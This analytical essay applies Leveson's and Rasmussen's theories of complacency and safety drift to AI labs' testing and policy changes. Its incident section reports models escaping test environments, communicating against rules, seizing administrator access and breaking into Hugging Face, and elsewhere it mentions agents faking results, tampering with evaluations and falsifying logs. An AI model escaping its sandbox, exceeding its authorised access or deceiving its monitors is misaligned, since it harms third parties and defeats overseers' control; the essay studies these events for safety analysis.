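# Complacency from past success: Nancy Leveson's account of safety erosion applied to AI labs

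## How Leveson and Rasmussen explain the erosion of safety after success

Some safety engineers regard long periods without a serious accident as a hazard in their own right for organisations that run dangerous technology. People come to believe that the danger has shrunk, so they cut tests and inspections that now look excessive, and the real danger grows even though no serious accident has occurred. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and engineering systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She built on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how ordinary working life pushes organisations toward accidents.

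Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the choice at the centre of this theory every few months. When neither the lab nor the public has noticed serious harm after a release, the lab has to decide whether the next model needs as much testing as the last. If Leveson is right, labs will tend to decide that it needs less.

### Safety as a control problem

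In her 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson proposed that accidents happen when nobody adequately controls how the parts of a system behave together. Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that starts with something breaking. One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. If anything went wrong, the computer was instructed to leave every setting alone and sound an alarm. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, as the computer was starting to increase the cooling water. The computer followed its instructions, sounding the alarm and leaving the water low, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents even though every component had worked.

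The safety control structure should have prevented this. It runs from operators up to regulators and includes the people, rules, technical controls and feedback channels that keep a system within safe limits. Each level constrains the one below through laws, budgets, standards or work instructions, and needs feedback from below through audits, test results and incident reports.

A controller, whether a person or a device, also needs a representation of the current state of what it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. A thermostat's model holds little more than the current and target temperatures, while a refinery manager's has to cover the condition of the safety equipment, the training of the staff and how closely people follow the rules. Controllers use feedback to keep the model up to date, so bad feedback makes it wrong. Leveson describes control rooms, including Three Mile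 Island's, where an indicator showed operators that a valve had moved when it had not, because the designers had wired it to detect power reaching the valve rather than the valve's position.

Delay makes this harder. If the effect of a decision takes years to appear, the people who made it will spend those years working from a process model that omits the effect.

### Leveson's argument, step by step

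Managers cannot measure risk directly. They have to estimate it from other factors, some of them unknown, and make decisions based on that estimate. Leveson argues that when managers lack good information about the state of their controls, they lower the estimate as time passes without an accident, even though nothing in the plant has changed at this stage.

Once a danger seems remote, the controls against it look like spare resources, and managers reduce them to gain speed or save money. Those controls were preventing accidents, so the real risk rises.

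In the third step, the mistake becomes a cycle. Even a badly weakened system usually runs for a while before a serious accident, so the first cut appears harmless. Managers take the absence of accidents as confirmation that they never needed the control, which makes the next cut easier to defend. In Leveson's account, this continues until a major loss, unless somebody detects the weakening first.

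She uses this to define "complacency", a word she says people use often and rarely define. "Complacency results from inaccurate process models and risk awareness," she writes. In this sense, complacency doesn't depend on laziness or bad character, and a conscientious manager who underestimates risk because of poor reports is complacent. Leveson therefore wants better channels for information about the controls. She criticizes safety policies that tell employees to "be mindful of weak signals", since employees can't know what to do from either "mindful" or "weak signals".

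Leveson had made a similar point earlier in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, which listed complacency and the discounting of software risk among the factors common to several lost missions. A 2017 summary of that paper describes success as "one of the progenitors of accidents" when it leads to overconfidence and cut corners.

Leveson concedes that a lack of accidents may reflect a strong safety control structure. But she argues that it may equally reflect the delay between relaxing a control and suffering the consequences, and that the accident count alone is not enough to tell which. She therefore proposes to define risk by how effectively the controls enforce safe behaviour. Under this definition, removing a control does not necessarily increase risk, because the control may have done nothing. Her argument gives good reason to distrust a clean record, but judging whether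 a particular relaxation was a mistake requires examining the control that was relaxed.

An organisation may also record few incidents because people have stopped reporting them. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, write that when the US Federal Aviation Administration gave immunity to pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled. When the agency withdrew the immunity, reports fell by a factor of six. The number of near-collisions probably did not change that much. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are the most useful feedback an organisation gets without anyone being hurt. Managers who take fewer reports to mean fewer near misses will form the wrong process model, even if the reports reach them without delay.

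### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen approached the problem through daily work. He pictured an organisation's activity as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means economic failure, and crossing the second means a workload that people cannot sustain. The third is the boundary of safe performance, which he called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. Past it, a normal variation in somebody's work can cause an accident.

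Inside the space, people have a good deal of freedom to try small changes in how they work, and Rasmussen compares the result to the random, Brownian motion of gas molecules. Two pressures give these changes a direction. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the organisation away from economic failure, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs, which moves them away from overload. Both pressures move work toward the third edge, and Rasmussen thought the outcome would "very likely be a systematic migration" in that direction. Safety campaigns can push back, but only while someone keeps them up, because the pressure they oppose never stops.

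People can also see from the accounts when money is running out, and exhausted staff complain, but the boundary of safe performance is much harder to locate. Rasmussen attributes this to dangerous systems having several layers of defence. When one person neglects one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. How close that person is to disaster depends on what colleagues elsewhere have done to the remaining layers. He traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate choices about the ship's design, berths, cargo, passengers and timetable. People in different parts of the business had each tried to save money locally, and none of them could see the whole operation.

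### Pressure and reassurance

It is tempting to run Rasmussen's account and Leveson's together, and safety writers, Leveson included, often do. They involve two different causes.

Production pressure, meaning pressure from cost, schedule or competition to deliver faster or with fewer checks, can erode safety even in an organisation without a good safety record. A company that had an accident last month still has bills to pay and tired employees. Rasmussen's 1997 diagram includes nothing about the organisation's past record. Leveson relies on the same mechanism in her chapter *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, where she replaces the old assumption that accidents are chance coincidences with a new one: "Systems will tend to migrate toward states of higher risk." She attributes this migration to competition, budgets and the local search for efficiency. She discusses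 false reassurance fully only later in the book, when she turns to complacency, and it requires a run of good results that people can misread.

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), an article about hospitals so full that a delayed discharge on one ward can stop surgery on another, most clearly separates the effect of pressure from the effect of the accident record. It adds a fourth line to the diagram, the margin that the organisation itself treats as the limit of acceptable practice, some way short of the true boundary. Pressure moves the work toward this margin, while the accident record changes where the margin lies. After a painful, publicised accident, the margin jumps inward. During long quiet periods it may creep outward, because staff cross it now and then, nothing happens, and the crossing becomes ordinary practice. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin" and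 point out that only an accident gives unambiguous information about where the true boundary lies.

If production pressure and false reassurance are distinct causes, they should produce different patterns. Production pressure alone should weaken controls when competition or costs intensify, even in a young organisation with no safety record to rely on, and an accident would not remove that pressure. False reassurance should lead to cuts in safety after periods without serious incidents, and a serious accident or frightening near miss should halt or reverse those cuts.

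Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, examines the loss of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in *Why we need new accident models*. The aircraft crashed in 2000 after a badly worn screw-and-nut assembly in its tail gave way. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing that assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and, after a change to a calendar schedule in 1996, about 2,550. Every extension kept aircraft earning money and followed years in which the previous interval had seemed fine, so financial pressure and reassurance from past success were both present. Dekker argues that an airline can measure the saving at once, but nobody can measure how much safety it has given up, so each success becomes the base for the next small step. That seems right as a description, but it doesn't show whether the intervals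 would have stretched anyway.

Dekker and Leveson disagree about whether safety conflicts with staying in business. Dekker holds that organisations can never fully reconcile the two goals. Leveson calls the conflict a myth, arguing that accidents ruin companies and that safer operation is generally more efficient over time. Even if she is right about the long run, managers work to this quarter's deadline, and that pressure is enough for Rasmussen's mechanism to operate.

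### How fewer incidents can reduce safety

Success can also erode safety even when nobody makes cuts. Marais and Leveson draw this as a feedback loop called "decreasing safety consciousness". A programme reduces incidents and makes the system safer, but those incidents had also kept people alert to how the system fails. As incidents disappear, the system goes "mute", people become less aware of the risks, and safety declines.

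Marais and Leveson take the idea from René Amalberti's work on "ultra-safe" systems, which have fewer than one disaster in ten million events. Amalberti argued that any fixed set of safety measures can improve safety only up to a limit, and that intensifying the same measures near that limit can make a system less safe. Marais and Leveson say that reducing incidents does help where accidents are still common. An industry therefore has to be very safe already before this loop becomes its main problem.

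Marais and Leveson describe complacency in a separate loop, which is closer to Leveson's later argument. Close oversight brings the accident rate down until people stop believing that accidents will happen. Oversight then looks draconian and expensive, and with budgets tight, managers and regulators reduce training, certification and inspection. Risk rises, and after a delay so does the accident rate. Engineers call this a balancing loop because it corrects itself, but here oversight returns only after enough accidents have happened. Marais and Leveson want organisations to set the level of oversight by continuously monitoring risk, so that the correction does not have to wait for casualties.

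Normalization of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, overlaps with complacency but is narrower. It is the process by which people come to accept departures from a safety norm because nothing bad followed. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, gives the typical sequence: staff report a substandard practice, no harm results, the practice continues, and eventually it is how things are done. Complacency requires neither a norm nor a departure from one. A lab that skips a test its own rules demand, and gradually stops regarding the omission as a breach, has normalized deviance. A lab that shortens the test through a proper amendment, because its managers wrongly believe the risk has fallen, is complacent but has broken no rule. The only record of its complacency may be a revised policy and an optimistic estimate, whereas the first lab may have a series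 of reported exceptions.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a lab tests its first model for 10 weeks and the release carries a 4% risk of serious harm. After each uneventful release, the lab cuts testing time by 20%. If risk is inversely proportional to testing time, a model tested for T weeks carries a risk of 4% × 10/T.

| Release | Weeks of testing | Risk of serious harm | Chance that every release so far passed quietly |
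|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6.3% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.8% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 9.8% | 71.1% |
| 6 | 3.3 | 12.2% | 62.4% |

By the sixth release, testing has fallen to 3.3 weeks, a third of its original length, and the risk of serious harm has tripled to 12.2%. Yet the chance that none of the first five releases caused serious harm is 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.9375 × 0.922 × 0.902, or 71%, so most labs that behaved this way would reach their sixth release with a perfect record. The cumulative chance of at least one serious harm first exceeds 50% at the eighth release, when testing lasts about two weeks.

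By comparison, a careful lab that keeps the full 10 weeks throughout has an 82% chance of getting through five releases quietly. Someone who first thought the two labs equally likely should, after seeing five quiet releases, put the chance that they are looking at the careful one at about 53%, up from 50%. Five quiet releases are too few to rule out even a constant risk of 45% per release at the usual 95% confidence level.

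The argument depends heavily on the assumption about testing time. If the last few weeks of testing seldom found anything, cutting them added little risk. If the lab has learned to do in three weeks what used to take ten, the risk may not have risen at all, and a sensible decision would have produced the same clean record. The table also doesn't show why the lab cut testing. A lab that cut testing by a fifth each time to beat a competitor, without considering its record, would have the same figures up to its first accident.

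### Watching the controls instead of the record

In that example, the length of testing changes at the second release, long before the outcomes show a problem. It is a leading indicator, a measurable sign that controls are weakening before an accident happens. Leveson holds that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and that organisations can prevent it by design or detect it through such indicators.

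Leveson uses "predictable" in a limited sense, which she takes from Rasmussen. People who adapt to pressure are optimising rather than acting at random, so anyone who knows the pressures can work out which way practice will move, but not when an accident will happen or what will set it off. Leveson recommends regular audits against the safety constraints that engineers identified during development, and safety standards that managers facing a deadline have no authority to weaken. NASA moved responsibility for its standards outside individual projects after losing the shuttle *Columbia*, and she cites the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines as proof that an organisation can resist the drift for decades.

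Detection may be harder than her wording suggests, particularly in software. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many of the most useful signals, such as how a team divides its effort or how much safety margin remains, are shares of a whole. When one share rises another must fall, and standard anomaly detection can confuse a harmless trade-off with accumulating risk. Software architecture also changes so often that a fixed set of measurements, or a model trained on them, can become outdated before the rare accident that would have tested it. A lab can easily count its weeks of testing but will find it much harder to know how many the next model needs.

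## What AI labs have relaxed and tightened since 2019

No frontier lab has an equivalent of the greasing interval in the Alaska Airlines case, a single number that outsiders can follow over thirty years. The evidence comes from the labs' published policies, what executives wrote when they changed course, press reports that rely on unnamed staff and, since the summer of 2026, an incident report. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, so it shows little about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A lab's stated reason for a change is also only the one it was willing to defend in public, and it may have had others.

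### GPT-2, then and in hindsight

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a smaller version of it. The Decoder quotes the company's worry that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. The post announcing the full release listed "no strong evidence of misuse so far" among the company's findings. OpenAI was therefore citing a clean record as it lifted the restriction, but it had spent the intervening months studying misuse with outside research groups, which makes that record stronger evidence than if nobody had looked for harm.

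In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was "becoming increasingly cautious" as its systems got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), it wrote that it had treated earlier systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it had expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expected gradual progress, in which a lab makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from it.

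Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and disputed this history. He said the release "was 100% consistent" with the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured, because the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Fortune, 2025). He also feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which a lab keeps releasing models unless someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

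In 2025 OpenAI used a theory about how AI develops to explain why it considered past caution "outsized". It did not argue that it could relax because GPT-2 had proved harmless. Still, it is hard to call past caution outsized without knowing how things turned out, and by then the public had used ChatGPT for more than two years without a catastrophe. The statement also came soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model in January. The statement removed no controls, and OpenAI warned in it that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

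### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

The clearest account of a weakened control came a month later, on 11 April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models for safety. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but now had days, sometimes less than a week. A current tester called this reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough work. The reported cause was competition, and none of these accounts mentions anyone at OpenAI citing a good safety record.

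OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, which could make up for the lost time. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The comparison between GPT-4 and later releases is rough, because GPT-4 was a new generation of model and some of the later releases were smaller updates.

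Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI revised its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argued that its tests had to keep pace because it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It would rely on a growing set of automated evaluations, and experts would do "deep dives" to check that the evaluations measured the right things.

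The revision also added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause openly acknowledges that production pressure could one day justify weaker safeguards. It does not itself weaken them, and the conditions would make it awkward to use the clause quietly, but OpenAI judges whether it has met those conditions.

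OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. To be included in the framework, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Other parts of the revision were stricter or at least clearer. OpenAI promised separate reports on whether safeguards work, and its *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the "Critical" level to have safeguards during development, before any release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, company leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

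### Altman's announcement about ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and built new tools, and would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised a chattier personality within weeks and, from December, erotica for adults who had verified their age.

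This came after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in August over his conversations with ChatGPT, and after the company added parental controls in September. Altman was citing a recent repair as a success, rather than a period without incidents. A repair can justify lifting a restriction only if someone has checked that it works, and his post contained no figures.

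Two weeks later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also said that a model update had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. These numbers support the claim of improvement better than the claim that the serious problems were over. OpenAI then missed its December date for adult content.

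### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI, explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this commitment. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

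For a while the policy made Anthropic tighten its controls without waiting for an accident. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It says it applied them even where it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, so a competitor's example can strengthen controls as well as weaken them.

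On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the structure with version 3.0, which separates the safeguards it will pursue regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). The main goals for its own future safeguards are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", so anyone who had relied on the old promise to stop lost a definite commitment.

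Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for action by others. The political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide some safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

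In the announcement, Anthropic counted among its successes that its existing safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost and that governments had drawn on its approach. It did not cite an absence of accidents as a reason for loosening anything. On biology, it reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests and that it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". The announcement is the company's own defence of a decision that gave it more freedom, so it may leave out some motives. But it reads much more like the work of a firm that feels it can't act alone than of one that thinks the danger has passed.

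Anthropic also added a promise to issue Risk Reports every three to six months, covering the gaps between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. It promised outside review of the reports in certain circumstances, though its models at the time did not yet require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

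### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The company had switched off some safeguards for these evaluations to measure everything the models could do. That is a defensible way to test a dangerous ability, but it makes safety depend more on the surrounding controls.

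OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May an internal team noticed that agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) were communicating with one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but models were on the public internet again a day later.

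The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, attributed the delay to inadequate monitoring.

The alert in June and the outage in July were near misses that reached people with the power to act. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how much the communication between agents mattered. The company already had monitors for chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, but had concentrated them on internal coding rather than on research. It now says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more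 than a day before the breach, though it ran that test in hindsight, when it knew what to look for.

OpenAI wrote that it had set its controls according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". In Leveson's terms, its process model was out of date. But OpenAI does not describe removing a monitor from research workloads, or say that earlier uneventful tests made anyone less careful. Its account does not show whether the on-call staff were reassured by past runs, reluctant to interrupt work, or unsure what they were looking at.

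Outside investigators can't fill that gap. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the models' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope, so the organisational history still comes mainly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They disclosed that they had considered the risk of discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

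Anthropic had a similar gap. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside labs had often gone through little safety testing. A lab can therefore tighten its release rules while keeping much weaker safeguards on its research.

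OpenAI promised to monitor all work in which models use tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also writing rules on who may stop an evaluation and when they must escalate a concern. Several of these measures were still in development when OpenAI published the report.

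### Tightening after July 2026

On 25 July, OpenAI shut down the model most responsible for the break-in. On 18 August, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

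OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two causes, the incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. The two arrived within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much either alone would have influenced OpenAI. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model, and said that stronger safeguards would be necessary.

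OpenAI still released the model, Astra, which was on sale by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause that rival labs would join. Former researchers had issued public warnings and employees had resigned. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, though Siddiqui does not link the shortage to the proposed pause.

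Later that month OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months, by Gioino's count. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

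The same day, Reuters (2026) reported a costlier decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its safety chief Saachi Jain, the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The test held up a product before release, as a working control should. But OpenAI made this decision after two escapes, so it is weak evidence of how the company would have treated the same result a year earlier.

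By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and public release, and reported that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI's language had also changed. In a policy statement, it repeated chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" and accepted that standards might require development to slow or stop.

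In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined public calls to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that labs could discuss safety (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers who brought that suit argued that the leaders' statements amounted to collusion. These calls don't show that any lab has slowed down, and a lab that asks for coordination is saying that competition limits what it will do alone.

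### What anyone has measured

Testing time is in principle the most useful leading indicator, but only two figures are public for OpenAI, six months and under a week, and both come from unnamed sources. There appears to be no published series of comparable figures for safety staff, safety spending or weeks of testing at any frontier lab. OpenAI announced "significantly more compute resources" for monitoring in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* but gave no amount.

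Disclosure is better documented. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, gave developers an average of 37 points out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The drop in 2025 is large, but the researchers changed both the questions and the companies they assessed between editions. The index also covers topics such as training data and labour, so a lower score does not necessarily mean weaker safety controls.

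Other counts are even harder to interpret. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The policy is changing faster, but the number of versions doesn't show whether it is getting stricter or looser. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by August 2026 in which agents defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tests the labs ran and how hard they looked.

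| Change | What came just before | Lab's stated reason | Did the lab cite past success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 release, 2019 | Months of staged release and research | Findings from that period | Yes, little sign of misuse |
| OpenAI's view of its GPT-2 caution, March 2025 | Two years of ChatGPT; DeepSeek's new model | Progress is gradual, so releases teach safety | Only by implication |
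| Shorter OpenAI tests, reported April 2025 | Heavy competition | Automation makes tests faster | No |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Heavy competition | A rival may release without safeguards | No |
| Looser ChatGPT restrictions, October 2025 | A lawsuit and new parental controls | Better safeguards and tools | Yes, success of a repair |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Unclear test results; little government action | One company cannot meet the old terms alone | Not for the promises it loosened |
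| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Hugging Face incident; Astra's test results | Both of these | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | A further escape; poor alignment results | Model fell short of standards | No |

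## Does the pattern fit frontier AI labs?

Leveson does not appear to have applied her argument to AI labs. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she lists overconfidence and complacency among the causes of accidents that recur across whole industries, but she mentions AI only to warn that it will make the work of process control operators harder. Her 2024 talk *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* lists machine learning among the technologies to which researchers are extending her hazard analysis. *Safety-III*, another 2026 paper, deals mainly with healthcare. Other people have applied her work to AI, but most have used her methods rather than her account of complacency.

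### From Leveson's methods to AI

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) turns seven lessons from Leveson's book into advice for people who build and govern AI. One lesson is that systems migrate toward higher risk, and Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to catch this early. His examples come from policing, welfare fraud detection and self-driving cars rather than frontier labs, and he doesn't claim that past success has made developers complacent. He also calls it naive to think that Leveson's strategies apply straightforwardly to AI, because AI systems are so flexible that an adequate process model is hard to write down. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) relies on Leveson for a similar criticism of the technical debate about AI safety.

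Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for the lessons of older disasters to apply. But they leave open whether Leveson's methods will work on it. Engineers normally specify what a component must do, whereas developers train a model on examples, so nobody writes a full account of how it should behave. Kroll and colleagues also worry that people will assume a system is safe because its safety analysis is complete.

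The LessWrong essay *Engineering a safer world* takes its title from Leveson's book, and in 2024, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, its author used one of her diagrams as a starting point for modelling loss of control. The essay points out a further difference, which is that a capable AI system can act on the people and systems meant to control it, for instance by falsifying logs or tampering with its own evaluations. At Three Mile Island, a wiring decision misled the operators. If a model can itself mislead its overseers, a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety than Leveson supposed.

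### False assurance from prior success

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest thing to a direct application of Leveson's account. It builds on Vaughan and Dekker and cites neither Leveson nor Rasmussen, but one of its four mechanisms is almost exactly Leveson's. This is "false assurance from prior success", in which people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The other three are production pressure; "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour keeps safety information from people who could act on it; and the erosion of independent oversight as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate.

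Barkett and colleagues take these mechanisms from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Before *Challenger*, engineers had openly recorded damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. They argue that when an AI lab's model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble, both the model and the tests seem vindicated. Each generation without a catastrophe then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next is more capable.

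This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. For the last step, Barkett and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of AI models, which predates ChatGPT, but no decision at any lab. They also say that the burden of proof now falls on people who urge caution, and support this mostly with theoretical writing about AI races and superintelligence. Their point about oversight is stronger. Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing's employees did safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

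The historical cases can't make up for this. Barkett and colleagues chose three thoroughly investigated disasters, which can show how erosion works but, as they concede, not how often it ends in failure. They also acknowledge that, for the labs, "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers might resign, and labs might revise their frameworks, because standards are eroding or because organisations are learning under difficult conditions.

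They suggest that researchers study the accounts of people who have left the labs. They say several of these accounts describe standards eroding as deployments kept passing without incident, which would be the most direct evidence of complacency so far. However, one of the three people they name is Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, which is a complaint about production pressure rather than complacency.

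### Young companies in a race

No frontier lab is much more than a decade old, and in 2019 nobody had an established way to release a language model. The six months that OpenAI gave testers for GPT-4 may have been a guess that turned out to be longer than necessary. If so, a shorter period doesn't depart from any established standard.

Barkett and colleagues reply that in a new industry, whatever companies do becomes the standard, so practices that would look deviant elsewhere attract no attention. That may be true, but normalization of deviance is harder to apply if there was never a norm. Leveson's concept of complacency fits a new industry better, since a new company can underestimate risk as easily as an old one. Labs have also had their own written standards since 2023, and outsiders can compare later decisions with those. The industry's youth does count against the loop that Marais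 and Leveson called "decreasing safety consciousness", because that loop begins when incidents have become very rare, and METR had counted 44 by August 2026.

Competition is a more serious rival explanation. A lab that fears losing customers has a reason to shorten its tests whatever its record, and competition was the reported cause of OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. The best reply is that competition explains why managers want to cut a control but not why they think it's safe. OpenAI's clause about rivals, for example, lets it adjust its safeguards only if it judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. A run of uneventful releases could easily make that judgement too optimistic.

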